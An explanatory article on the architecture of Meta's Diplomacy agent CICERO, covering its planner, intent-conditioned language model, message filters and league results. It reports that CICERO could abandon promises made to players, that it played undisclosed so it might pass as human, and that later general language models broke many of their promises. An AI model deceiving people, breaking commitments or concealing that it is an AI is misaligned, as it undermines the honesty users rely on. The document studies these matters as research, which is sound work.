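# CICERO's architecture: how Meta's Diplomacy agent joined dialogue to strategic planning

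## Diplomacy and the parts of CICERO

CICERO is a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move their pieces at the same time. Meta's Fundamental AI Research team (FAIR) built it, and *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) described it in the journal *Science*. CICERO's planner predicts what the other players will do and chooses its moves, while a language model writes its messages. The messages have to match the planned moves, because a player who asks for one thing and does another soon runs out of allies, and the rules make it hard to succeed without them.

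### The rules

The board is a map of Europe shortly before the First World War, divided into 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers. Each player controls one great power (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) and starts with three centers, or four for Russia, and one unit, an army or a fleet, for each. The other 12 centers start unoccupied. A power can keep only as many units as it has centers, so capturing centers lets it build more units, which help it capture more centers. A player who reaches 18 centers wins outright.

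Each game year has a spring turn, a fall turn, and a winter adjustment in which players add or remove units. In spring and fall, the players first talk, then secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal all the orders together. The rules determine the results without dice. An order tells a unit to hold its place, move to a neighboring region, support another unit, or, for fleets, carry an army across water. An action is the full set of orders a player submits for a turn.

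All units have the same strength, and only one can occupy a region. If Germany sends an army from Berlin to Silesia while Russia sends one there from Warsaw, both stay where they were. A lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender either. A unit can break the deadlock by giving up its own move to support another unit's move or defence, which then counts as two units against one. The supporting unit may belong to a different player. Since everyone starts with three or four units and has several neighbors to watch, few players can spare enough of their own units to advance without help. *The Rules of Diplomacy* (Renegade Game Studios, 2023) states, "In order to survive, a player needs help from others."

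Agreements between players are not binding. In one of the rulebook's examples, Russia promises Germany to move an army out of Prussia but leaves it there, which blocks two German units lined up behind it. Even honest allies have to agree on exact orders every turn, because support for a move from Vienna to Bohemia does nothing if the army in Vienna goes somewhere else. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, and a player often has more than 10<sup>20</sup> possible actions in a single turn.

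### Why self-play is not enough

The programs that beat the best humans at chess, Go and poker relied on self-play, which means learning by playing against copies of oneself. Such a program typically learns a policy, a probability distribution over the actions a player might take, and a value function, a network that estimates each player's expected final score from a board position. In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, suitable self-play algorithms converge on a policy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. The program doesn't need to know how humans play, because an opponent cannot gain an advantage on average by playing unexpectedly.

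That guarantee doesn't hold when players need to cooperate. Suppose two allies want to attack a third player, and one of them must move while the other supports. Either ally can be the one to move, but the attack fails if they expect different arrangements. Game theorists call each arrangement an equilibrium, because neither ally gains by departing from it alone. Self-play will settle on some equilibrium, but not necessarily the one that people use.

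In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues showed this happening in a version of the game without messages. They trained an agent, DORA, by self-play with no human data. In a two-player variant, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. But in the seven-player game, where an equal share is 14.3%, one DORA scored 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent that had learned from human games. One SearchBot against six DORAs scored 1.1%. They also trained a second DORA from a different random start, and each version scored only about 3 to 8% against six copies of the other.

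*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a later tournament of 200 games in which the same kind of agent played with people, again without messages. DORA averaged 13% over its 50 games. Diplodocus-High, which had also learned by self-play but with a penalty for straying from human play, averaged 27%. The standard errors were 3 and 4 percentage points, so luck probably doesn't explain the gap. DORA's score was about what an average player gets, but far below what self-play achieves in the two-player game.

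Dialogue makes the difficulty worse. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that an agent that learned from scratch to use an open communication channel would almost certainly not arrive at English, and earlier negotiation experiments had already produced agents that completed their task in language no person could interpret. Six-player poker is one apparent exception to the argument, since self-play from scratch did reach superhuman strength there. CICERO's developers suggest that this is because poker gives its players few opportunities to cooperate.

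The obvious remedy is an imitation model, which learns to predict what human players did or wrote, but in chess, Go and Diplomacy such models play worse than the people they copy. CICERO combines imitation with self-play. Imitation models keep its predictions and language close to human practice, and self-play, with a penalty like the one for Diplodocus, provides the value function.

The human examples came from the website webDiplomacy.net. Bakhtin and colleagues obtained 125,261 games, of which 40,408 contained dialogue. Those games included 12,901,662 messages between players, or around 320 per game. The site removed account identities and automatically redacted personal information before handing over the data. The games without dialogue were still useful because they show how people move on the board, though not how they negotiate those moves.

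### One message through the system

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the system with an exchange in which CICERO, playing Austria, negotiates with Italy. CICERO proposes working together and asks Italy for support into Bohemia. Italy asks whether Austria would support it into Bulgaria in return. The right reply depends on what CICERO is going to do, so the planner runs before CICERO writes it.

An imitation model takes the board, its recent history, and the messages CICERO has exchanged with the other players, and makes a first prediction of every player's policy for the turn. The prediction depends on the conversation as well as on the position of the pieces, so the trade Italy has just offered affects it.

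The planner then revises the prediction with piKL, an algorithm that favors actions with a high expected score but penalizes departures from what humans would probably do. To find the expected score, the program simulates a combination of actions by all seven players and applies the value function to the resulting board. This gives CICERO a forecast for each of the other players and a single action for itself. In the example, that action includes moving the army in Vienna to Bohemia.

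CICERO next forms an intent, a set of planned actions for the sender and recipient for this turn and the next few. The intent connects the planner to the language model. Austria's half is the action that CICERO currently plans to play. For Italy's half, CICERO picks whichever of Italy's plausible actions serves Austria best. Here, Italy's unit in Tyrolia supports the move from Vienna to Bohemia.

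The language model receives the intent, the board and the conversation, and writes several candidate messages. Filters remove candidates that are nonsensical, conflict with the intent or would damage Austria's position. In the reply that passes the filters, CICERO accepts Italy's terms and writes that it has ordered its unit in Serbia to support the Italian unit's move from Greece to Bulgaria.

Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022), the company's announcement, lists four steps in this cycle: predict, plan, write and filter. CICERO recomputes its intents every time it sends or receives a message, and when the negotiation period closes it plays the last action it computed. A promise to Italy therefore does not bind CICERO. The planner gives some weight to actions that fit what CICERO has already written, but if a later message from Turkey made the support in Serbia look disadvantageous enough, CICERO could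 leave it out of its final orders. The message to Italy would then turn out to be false, even though it matched CICERO's plan when it was sent.

CICERO took 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message, and in fast games new messages often arrived sooner than that. If each one had restarted the whole computation, CICERO might never have sent a reply. The team therefore gave each of the six conversations its own machine, with one more to update the orders, and restarted the computation for a conversation only when that partner wrote. As a result, a message to Italy could fail to reflect what Turkey had just written.

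### Deciding whether to write

CICERO first has to decide whether to write to a given player. Sending too few messages leaves it without allies, while sending too many leads the language model into conversations unlike those it was trained on, where it starts to produce nonsense. Oddly timed messages might also reveal that CICERO is a program.

A separate imitation model, the message scheduler, decides when CICERO writes and to whom. It learned from human games to predict how long a player would wait before writing to a particular recipient, or whether the player would never write. During a game, CICERO runs the scheduler for each of the six other players and reruns it as the conversation changes. Meta's researchers tuned its readiness to reply on 59 situations labeled by annotators, and it made the right choice 92% of the time on those same situations.

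But copying how often people write turned out to be a poor idea. The top 5% of players by rating sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average player in the data, so a faithful copy of the average would miss chances to coordinate. The scheduler was also blind to CICERO's intents. It could stay silent toward Italy on the very turn when the plan needed Italian support. Bakhtin and colleagues overrode it with two rules:

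- In the first two game years, CICERO tries to send every player at least one message each turn.
- In any year, it tries to write to a player if its first intent for the turn has either of them supporting or convoying the other, or has both attacking the same opponent.

After the first two years, the second rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns but accounted for less than about 16% of messages.

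The scheduler timed messages poorly because the webDiplomacy data do not record when turns began and ended. It often scheduled a message too close to the deadline for a reply, or after the deadline. The team therefore used the model only to decide whether to write and ignored its timing. CICERO instead waited 15 seconds, or as long as a full round of planning and writing took if that was longer.

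### The 2022 league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy.net, where players had five minutes to negotiate each turn and games finished within two hours. It sent 5,277 messages, about 130 per game.

Outright wins are rare in such games, so the score needs explaining. Play stopped at the end of the game year 1908. If nobody had reached 18 centers by then, the players divided the points in proportion to the squares of their holdings. A player with *C<sub>i</sub>* centers receives

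*C<sub>i</sub>*² / Σ<sub>j</sub> *C<sub>j</sub>*²

where the sum runs over all seven players. Say five players survive with 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centers. The squares add up to 250, so the leader takes 40% of the points with 29% of the centers, and the players on 5 take 10% each. An outright winner takes everything. Either way the scores in a game add up to 100%, and an equal share is 14.3%.

CICERO's mean score was 25.8%, and the mean for its 82 human opponents was 12.4%. Meta reports that CICERO more than doubled the human average. That is correct, but the human figure largely follows from CICERO's, because when one player takes 25.8%, the other six share the remaining 74.2%, or about 12.4% each. CICERO scored about 1.8 times the equal share of 14.3% that a typical player would get.

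| Group | CICERO's rank by mean score |
| --- | --- |
| All participants | 10th of 83 |
| More than one game | 4th of 46 (top 10%) |
| Five or more games | 2nd of 19 |

Six of the nine people above CICERO in the full list had played only one game, so their averages reflect a single result each. Among regular players, the one who ranked above CICERO averaged 35% over 11 games. CICERO also came first among 21 participants in an eight-game tournament within the league, which ranked players by their best three games. These results put it well above the league average. They are weaker evidence of how it compares with the very best players, since the typical opponent appeared in only about three games, and the authors expect formats with longer negotiation to be harder.

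The opponents did not know that one of the players was a program. The website tells its users in general terms that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI agents, but nobody told the participants that CICERO was in these games. Bakhtin and colleagues say they wanted to see whether the agent could pass as a human. They also expected disclosure to distort the results, because players would try to find the machine and then favor it or gang up on it. This second concern had some basis, since several players in their earlier experiments without dialogue commented that they had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it.

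During the games, no player indicated in a message that they believed they were facing an AI. One player voiced a suspicion about one of CICERO's accounts in a chat after a game, but it did not spread. After the research ended, the team told all the participants that they had played with an AI and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

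## Dialogue controlled by planned moves

CICERO's language model has to write messages that fit an intent supplied by the planner. Records of human games contain plenty of messages but don't show what each writer was planning, so Bakhtin and colleagues had to reconstruct the plans behind nearly 13 million messages before they could train a model to write from a plan.

### The language model

They started with R2C2, a network with 2.7 billion parameters that had learned from internet text to restore damaged passages. It is an encoder-decoder, which means that one part reads an input text and another part writes the output, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Bakhtin and colleagues then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, to predict each message in the webDiplomacy games. For every message, the model received the following information, written out as text:

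- the sender's conversations with all six other players
- the position on the board and the orders from earlier turns
- the sender's rating, from 1 to 5
- details such as the length of turns and the time since the last message
- the intent

Call the message *y*, its intent *z* and the rest of the input *x*. Training minimizes

−Σ<sub>k</sub> log *p*(*y<sub>k</sub>* | *x*, *z*, *y*<sub><k</sub>)

where *y<sub>k</sub>* is the message's *k*-th token and *y*<sub><k</sub> the tokens before it. The penalty is large when the model gives a low probability to what the person actually wrote next.

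In an illustrative example from the paper's supplement, Turkey writes to Austria in the fall of 1902. In the intent, Turkey's fleet moves from the Aegean Sea to the Ionian Sea with support from Austria's fleet in Greece. The message, which the model must learn to predict, asks Austria for that support. The intent also extends to the next spring, so it includes an army that Austria will build in Trieste over the winter.

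A model trained only to imitate will reproduce the mix of messages in its data, which come from players of every level. The rating partly corrects this. The developers sorted players into five groups of roughly equal size by Elo rating, a measure of strength based on game results, so the model could learn how messages differ between the groups. During play they always set the rating to 5, which means roughly the top 20%, so that CICERO imitates better players. But a message typical of a strong player in a given position may still not suit the action CICERO is about to take, so the model also needs the intent.

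Opening messages have no earlier conversation to set their style, and their quality varied a lot. The team added two messages, written by Diplomacy experts and addressed to other players, to the history that the model reads before writing its first message. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, participants preferred the one written with these examples 73% of the time.

### Reconstructing the plans behind human messages

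Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the actions that its sender and recipient will most likely take, in the current turn and several future turns, if no further dialogue follows. The definition covers only actions on the board, not tone, motives or anything else a message might convey.

The team trained another network, the intent model, to predict players' actions from their dialogue and the board, and used its predictions to label messages. Using the orders that the two players submitted at the end of the turn would have been simplest, but those orders wouldn't match a message if the sender was lying or later messages changed the plan. The language model would then learn from the mismatches that intents are a poor guide to what it should write.

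They wanted this model to learn from players who did what they said, but the data don't mark which players lied. They therefore estimated how likely each turn was to provoke an accusation. A dialogue model trained without intents looked at the turn's conversations and at the position at the start of the next turn. It then gave the probability that one player would write something like "you lied to me last turn" to another. The lie score for a turn is

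*L*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *D<sub>t</sub>*) = max<sub>i,j</sub> Σ<sub>m∈M</sub> *P*<sub>i→j</sub>(*m* | *s*<sub>t+1</sub>, *D<sub>t</sub>*)

where *D<sub>t</sub>* is the dialogue in turn *t*, *s*<sub>t+1</sub> is the next position, and *M* is a set of such accusations. The maximum runs over pairs of players, so one probable accusation is enough to give the turn a high score, whether or not anyone really complained. The team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores from the intent model's training data. That figure is a cutoff they chose, not an estimate of how often people lie in Diplomacy.

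The trained intent model then labeled every message in the data, including the dishonest ones. For each label, the team cut the conversation off right after the message so that nothing written later could affect the prediction. To predict the sender's actions, the model used everything the sender had sent or received up to that point. To predict the recipient's actions, it used only the conversation between the two.

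Finally, the team added a fake agreement to the end of the shortened conversation, with each player telling the other, "I've entered those orders." A request for support doesn't show whether the recipient will help, but with the agreement added, the intent model predicts the orders that would follow if the recipient said yes. The language model therefore learns to ask for support when the intent has the recipient giving it. The added agreement also means that a false promise is usually labeled with the promised action, because the intent model has learned to predict that people will keep their word.

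The paper gives an example conversation between England and France. England asks whether France wants the English unit in the North Sea to support the French unit in Belgium. France says no, because that unit is moving to Holland. England replies that it will support the move.

The two players' final orders are for the North Sea to support Belgium to Holland and for Belgium to move to Holland. Those orders would be the wrong label for England's opening question, which was about helping the French unit stay where it was. When the team cuts the conversation after that question and adds the agreement, the intent model predicts that Belgium holds with support from the North Sea. England's last message comes after France's correction, so the label changes to the supported move into Holland. In training, the language model receives this label and the conversation up to France's answer, and learns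 to produce England's reply.

To check the labels, Meta's researchers marked by hand the orders expressed in 194 messages. "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", for example, expresses an order sending the army in Munich to Burgundy. They then counted how often the predicted actions contained these orders as they added improvements one at a time.

| Version of the intent model | Predictions containing the marked orders |
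| --- | --- |
| Basic model | 77% |
| Starting from a network already fine-tuned on Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| Adding the fake agreement | 93% |
| Removing the turns with the highest lie scores | 97% |

The errors fell from about 45 messages to about 6. The largest gain came from starting with a network already trained on Diplomacy players' messages, though the gains might have differed if the team had added the improvements in another order. The test also covers only part of each label. An action includes an order for every unit, but a message may mention just one or two, and the test doesn't check the other orders.

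### Choosing an intent during a game

When CICERO plays, the planner supplies the intents instead of the intent model. CICERO's half of the intent is the action it currently plans to take, which keeps its messages consistent with its orders. However, CICERO may reveal an attack to the player it is about to attack. And because people rarely announce attacks honestly, a hostile intent can give the language model an input unlike anything in its training. The team relied on the message filters to handle both problems.

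The recipient's half is closer to a proposal, and CICERO uses two policies to judge which actions are plausible. One is the planner's prediction of the recipient's action. The other comes from the imitation intent model, which learned from the labeled data to predict the intent of the next message a human would send. An action *a* qualifies if

π(*a*) ≥ 0.1 × max<sub>a′</sub> π(*a*′)

holds for both policies. If the planner gives Italy's most likely action a probability of 40%, for example, any other action needs at least 4%, and it must pass the same test with the imitation intent model's probabilities.

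The planner's test removes actions that Italy is unlikely to take, given the conversation and Italy's interests. The imitation intent model's test removes proposals that people rarely make in that situation, because the language model would have few training examples of how to word them. From the actions that remain, CICERO picks the one with the highest expected score for itself, assuming it plays its own planned action. If no action passes both tests, it uses the imitation intent model's most likely action.

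As a result, the intent may differ from the moves CICERO predicts. CICERO could ask Italy for support even if it predicts that Italy is several times more likely to hold its position. This is how the system goes beyond imitation, since its messages are based on the moves its planner rates as most useful rather than those people usually propose.

The imitation intent model extends the current turn's intent to future turns by adding the moves that people would most likely have in mind next. The planner is not directly involved, which saves time, and the developers considered this a small loss because the later position is so uncertain.

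The paper shows how the messages change when CICERO, playing England, receives three different intents in the same position:

- England convoys an army to Belgium with French and German support. CICERO asks France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?", where Edi is Edinburgh.
- England convoys the army to Norway and supports France into Belgium. CICERO offers France that support and says it will otherwise probably "poke" Holland.
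- England convoys the army to Norway and also moves to the Barents Sea, against Russia. CICERO tells Germany about both moves but asks Russia only whether an army in Norway would be a problem.

The message to Russia is consistent with the intent but leaves out its most hostile part. The language model does not have to mention every order in an intent, and it learned which ones to mention from training on human messages.

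### Expert ratings

To test how reliably this works, Bakhtin and colleagues compared three versions of the model. One received only the dialogue, another also received the board state and past orders, and the full version received the intent as well. Two expert players rated the unfiltered messages that each version generated in 126 situations.

| Information given to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
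| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Dialogue and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Dialogue, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

"High quality" meant notably good compared with what an average human would write. The board information did the most to stop messages from contradicting the position. Adding intents cut the number of messages that conflicted with the plan from 21 to 9. The plain model knew nothing of the plan, yet 76% of its messages were consistent with it, which may be because vague or friendly messages rarely conflict with anything.

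The evidence that intents improved quality is weaker. The rise from 29% to 37% is only 10 more messages out of 126. Treating the two sets of ratings as independent samples gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points for that difference, so chance could account for it. The 16-point improvement from the plain model to the full one is much harder to attribute to chance.

Both raters co-wrote the paper. They knew that a model had written every message but not which version, which should have kept them from favoring the full model. They also chose the situations, picking ones they found interesting from human games outside the training data. The percentages may therefore differ in ordinary positions, where there is less to negotiate.

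The team also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the messages that humans wrote. It fell from 8.02 to 7.94 with the board and to 7.70 with intents. This confirms that the model uses the intents, but it isn't separate evidence of better writing, because the intent model labels each message after reading it, so the label contains some of the message's content.

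### What an intent cannot express

An intent contains only orders, but people negotiate about much more. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limited CICERO's control over asking questions, explaining its actions and revealing information strategically. CICERO did ask questions, as the messages to France and Russia show, but the planner could not identify missing information and direct the language model to ask for it.

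An intent covers moves only through the next turn with movement orders, so CICERO's advice about a longer campaign has to come largely from what the language model learned from human players. For example, in a test game against one of the paper's authors, CICERO, playing Austria, encouraged Italy to try a "lepanto", a well-known Italian attack on Turkey by sea.

The developers considered richer intents that would cover other players' actions, focus on particular orders or set a tone. They rejected the idea because richer intents are harder to label in human messages, harder for the planner to choose and more likely to include combinations absent from the language model's training data.

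### Language models without a separate planner

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy with no fine-tuning on the game and no separate planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness, a program that turns the board into text, passes messages between models and submits their orders. Each model both writes its messages and chooses its moves.

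The sequence is nearly the reverse of CICERO's. The model negotiates first, then writes a summary for its own later use. The summary includes its "intent" for the turn, which covers the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. In response to another prompt, it then reasons about the position and writes its orders. Its messages can still follow a plan, because the prompts include its goals and notes from earlier turns, but the harness doesn't choose moves in advance and make the messages fit them.

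This is much simpler to build, but the models made mistakes that CICERO's design largely avoids. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders as invalid. Mistral-Small, a small model, ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. This fell to 24.1% after Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompts to demand attacks.

The models also often broke their promises. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to find promises in the messages of four models, over eight games each, and to judge whether the next orders kept them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two in between. The models broke promises of support most often, at rates of 66 to 76%. Some of these failures may have been botched orders rather than deception, since GPT-4o also counted a failure to act as a broken promise. These figures are not comparable with CICERO's 93%,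 which is based on comparing messages with the plan at the time of writing, not with the final orders.

In the main benchmark by Duffy and colleagues, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. No humans took part, and the models were not tested against CICERO. The results show that general models from 2025 could get through whole games of negotiation, but not how they would have done against CICERO or in the league where it played. *DipLLM* (2025) compares a fine-tuned language model with CICERO, but in games without messages.

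## Predicting the other players and choosing moves

CICERO needs to predict what the other six players will do. A model that imitates people can make such predictions, but a false message can easily mislead it. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which the imitation model assigns a probability of about 94% to England convoying an army to Norway, a natural follow-up to England's opening. Russia would much prefer that army to go to Belgium, and writes to England, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!", although England never agreed to this. With that message in the conversation, the same model assigns a probability of 85% to the convoy to Belgium.

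The researchers explain that people rarely send such thanks unless there really is an agreement. The model learned that the thanks and the move occur together, but not that the agreement causes both. If CICERO played England and simply followed the model, Russia could direct England's army by thanking England for moves it never promised. The model also doesn't check whether the move is good for England, and piKL adds this check.

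### Balancing habit and expected score

piKL treats each turn as a small game in which all the players choose actions at once and then receive the scores that the value function expects from the resulting position. It assumes that player *i* wants to maximize

*U<sub>i</sub>*(π<sub>i</sub>, π<sub>−i</sub>) = *u<sub>i</sub>*(π<sub>i</sub>, π<sub>−i</sub>) − λ *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>i</sub> ‖ τ<sub>i</sub>)

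where π<sub>i</sub> is the player's policy, π<sub>−i</sub> the policies of everyone else, and *u<sub>i</sub>* the player's expected score under those policies. The anchor policy τ<sub>i</sub> is the imitation model's prediction for the player. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy departs from the anchor:

*D*<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>i</sub> ‖ τ<sub>i</sub>) = Σ<sub>a</sub> π<sub>i</sub>(*a*) log(π<sub>i</sub>(*a*) / τ<sub>i</sub>(*a*))

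The penalty is zero when the player's policy is identical to the anchor policy, and large when the player often takes actions that have low probability under the anchor. The anchor strength λ scales this penalty. A very large λ gives a prediction close to pure imitation, while a λ near zero describes a player who cares only about the score.

piKL works out the policies by repeated updates. On iteration *t* it computes, for each player,

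π<sub>i</sub><sup>Δt</sup>(*a*) ∝ τ<sub>i</sub>(*a*) exp(*Q<sub>i</sub>*<sup>t−1</sup>(*a*) / λ)

where *Q<sub>i</sub>*<sup>t−1</sup>(*a*) is the player's expected score from action *a* if the others follow the policies predicted so far. The sign ∝ means that piKL then scales the results to add up to 1. It averages this new policy with those from earlier iterations, giving each the same weight:

π<sup>t</sup> = ((*t* − 1)/*t*) π<sup>t−1</sup> + (1/*t*) π<sup>Δt</sup>

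The averaging helps because the players' best actions depend on one another. If Italy looks likely to attack, Austria should defend, which makes the attack less attractive. Without averaging, the predictions could keep swinging back and forth.

Here is one update with invented numbers. Suppose Italy can either support Austria or attack it. The anchor policy gives support 80% and attack 20%, but the expected scores are 0.14 for support and 0.17 for attack, on a scale where 1 is all the points in the game. The new odds of attack against support are

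(0.20 / 0.80) × exp((0.17 − 0.14) / λ)

At λ = 0.03 the exponential is *e*, about 2.72, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68 and the probability of an attack rises to 40%.

| Anchor strength λ | Support | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.03 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 17% | 83% |

When one action's expected score exceeds another's by λ, the update multiplies the odds of the better action by *e*. Russia's false message of thanks raises the anchor probability of the convoy to Belgium, but piKL then lowers the predicted probability because the move has a low expected score for England. Bakhtin and colleagues report that planning eliminates the weakness in their example. The formula implies, however, that a lie could still shift the prediction if acting on it would lower England's expected score only slightly.

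*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the algorithm, piKL, and tested it in Diplomacy without messages. The tests used 226 human games to measure how well it predicted people's orders and 700 games against six copies of the imitation model to measure its strength. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people about as accurately as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search with no anchor and also predicted people better. A little imitation therefore improved the search's score, at least against opponents that themselves imitated people.

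The CICERO paper's supplement cites this work as evidence that piKL models strong Diplomacy players better than imitation does, which slightly overstates the findings. Jacob and colleagues found clear gains in accuracy in chess and Go, where they used a different search with a similar penalty. In Diplomacy, they report no clear gain in accuracy over imitation, but piKL played much better while matching imitation's accuracy.

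Their mathematical guarantees are also weaker for seven players than for two. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average policies approach an equilibrium of the original game, with an error that shrinks as λ does. In a game like Diplomacy, the proof shows that each player's average regret goes to zero, so after enough iterations, no fixed policy would have done noticeably better against the others' play, once the penalty is included.

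### Allowing for different types of player

CICERO uses Distributional Lambda piKL (DiL-piKL) instead of piKL with a single λ, which would treat all players as equally ready to depart from habit. Bakhtin and colleagues introduced DiL-piKL in their paper on Diplodocus. On each iteration, the algorithm draws a λ at random for each player and uses it in that player's update. CICERO draws from six equally likely values between 0.001 and 0.3, each about three times the one before.

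Each value can stand for a type of player. Someone with a λ of 0.3 mostly does what the imitation model predicts, while someone with a λ of 0.001 will abandon a usual move, or a promise, for a small gain. Because a player's type is unknown, CICERO's prediction mixes them. In the example with Italy, averaging one update over all six values gives the attack a probability of about 62%. The developers wanted CICERO to favor plans that hold up against both types.

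They also adjusted λ to the position, after noticing informally that people seem to respond less to a given difference in score when the outcome is very uncertain. CICERO multiplies each λ by

√(Var<sub>i</sub> + 0.01²) / 0.05

where Var<sub>i</sub> is the variance of player *i*'s estimated score over 100 short simulations. If those estimates typically vary by 0.1, for example, λ roughly doubles. On the first turn CICERO multiplies λ by another 10, so that it expects, and plays, about the same variety of openings as people do.

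A simpler design would accept the imitation model's predictions and train an agent to respond to them as well as possible. The Diplodocus paper tested such an agent, BRBot. In games among a pool of programs, BRBot scored 18%, against 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. In the tournament with people it scored 23%, against 27% and 26%, but the standard errors were 4 points, so these differences are too small to show which agent was stronger. The paper suggests that BRBot is weaker because it prepares for blunders that the imitation model predicts but people seldom make.

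Diplodocus assumes a range of λ values for the other players but uses a low one to choose its own moves, which lets it depart from convention when that helps. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop CICERO, recalls a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's original supply centers, which players who can't exchange messages would often treat as an act of war, and it finished in an extremely strong position. Pure imitation would rarely produce such a move, though one remembered game proves little about Diplodocus's strength.

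### Planning a turn

CICERO also uses a lower λ for itself than it typically assumes for others. Before planning, it cuts the enormous number of possible actions down to 35 per player. It samples 30 from the imitation model, which takes the dialogue as input. It then takes up to 1,024 samples from a faster policy, which was trained through self-play and does not use dialogue, and keeps the 30 that this policy rates most likely. From the combined 60, it keeps the 35 that the imitation model rates most likely. The self-play policy can therefore add strong moves that people would rarely think of, but they stay on the list only if the imitation model rates them likely enough.

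CICERO then predicts each opponent separately. Diplodocus runs DiL-piKL for all seven players together, but that would treat private conversations as public. If CICERO, playing Italy, discusses a move to Venice with Austria, France shouldn't be able to react to it. CICERO therefore runs six calculations, each between itself and one other player, with anchor policies based on the conversation those two have shared. Each calculation has 256 iterations, and on each iteration CICERO does the following:

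1. It draws a λ for itself and for the other player, and samples an action for each from the resulting policies.
2. It samples actions for the remaining five players from the self-play policy, given the first two actions.
3. It simulates the turn, applies the value function to the new position and updates the estimates for the two players.

The six forecasts are separate, but the opponents are also talking to one another. Germany may have agreed to support France into either Ruhr or Munich, and CICERO can't see which. If it combined its forecasts as they stand, it would often pair German support for one region with a French move to the other. To correct this, CICERO samples 1,000 combinations of the six opponents' actions and gives each combination **a** the weight

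*w*(**a**) = π<sub>RL</sub>(**a**) / Π<sub>j</sub> π<sub>RL</sub>(*a<sub>j</sub>*)

where π<sub>RL</sub> is the self-play policy. The top is the probability it gives to the whole combination, and the bottom is what that probability would be if the players acted independently.

Suppose this policy makes Germany equally likely to support a move to Ruhr or Munich, and France equally likely to move to either, but the two choices match 90% of the time. Each matching pair has a probability of 0.45, compared with 0.25 if the choices were independent, so its weight is 0.45/0.25, or 1.8. Each mismatched pair has a probability of 0.05, so its weight is 0.2. If CICERO's separate forecasts for the two players are also even, the weights raise the share of matching pairs from 50% to 90%.

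Finally, CICERO chooses the action *a* that maximizes

*u<sub>i</sub>*(*a*, π<sub>−i</sub>) + 0.003 × log τ<sub>i</sub>(*a*)

CICERO chooses its action using two terms. The first is its expected score against the reweighted forecast of the other players' moves. The second favors actions that the imitation model rates as likely for CICERO given its conversations, which are usually actions that fit what it has told other players. The chosen action also becomes CICERO's half of the intent for its messages.

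To see how much the second term matters, compare action A, which fits the dialogue, with action B, which doesn't. If the anchor policy gives A four times the probability of B, CICERO chooses B when

*u*(B) − *u*(A) > 0.003 × log 4 ≈ 0.004

That is 0.4 percentage points of the final score, in a game where an equal share is 14.3%. Even if the anchor policy favored A by 1,000 to 1, a gain of about 0.021 would be enough. CICERO therefore uses consistency with the dialogue to choose between actions of similar value, but rarely gives up a clear advantage for it. The low threshold also protects CICERO against the false thanks. If Norway had all of the remaining 15%, CICERO would need a gain of about 0.005 to choose it over Belgium.

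The value function doesn't take messages as input either, so if CICERO breaks a promise, its planning accounts for any loss of trust only to the extent that the board and recent orders reflect it.

### Responding to three replies

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the planner's behavior with a position in which CICERO, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England that both would benefit from ending. CICERO has just proposed a truce that would let England focus on Russia while France turns to Italy, and the researchers compare three possible replies from England.

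In the first, England agrees to leave the English Channel if France's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. CICERO now predicts with 85% probability that England will withdraw to the North Sea. It moves its fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

In the second, England refuses, saying it can't trust France after they have fought all game. CICERO puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%, keeps its armies on the coast and attacks Edinburgh with its fleet.

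In the third, England again offers to leave the Channel, but only if France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. CICERO withdraws its fleet to the North Atlantic but leaves the armies where they are, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

CICERO has no separate component for detecting lies in incoming messages. It refuses part of England's third reply, which sounds as friendly as the first, because the moves England asks for have a low expected score. The planner therefore takes messages into account but doesn't always do what they ask. The three replies are chosen examples, so they don't show how often CICERO trusts the wrong player.

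### Training the value function without dialogue

Both the forecasts and the final choice of move depend on the value function. Human games alone are poor training data for it, because the webDiplomacy data contain only about 100,000 final results, and a game's result is a very noisy guide to how good any earlier position was. Self-play can supply far more positions, but an agent trained that way can drift from human conventions, as DORA did. Simulating full conversations in every training game would have taken an enormous amount of compute.

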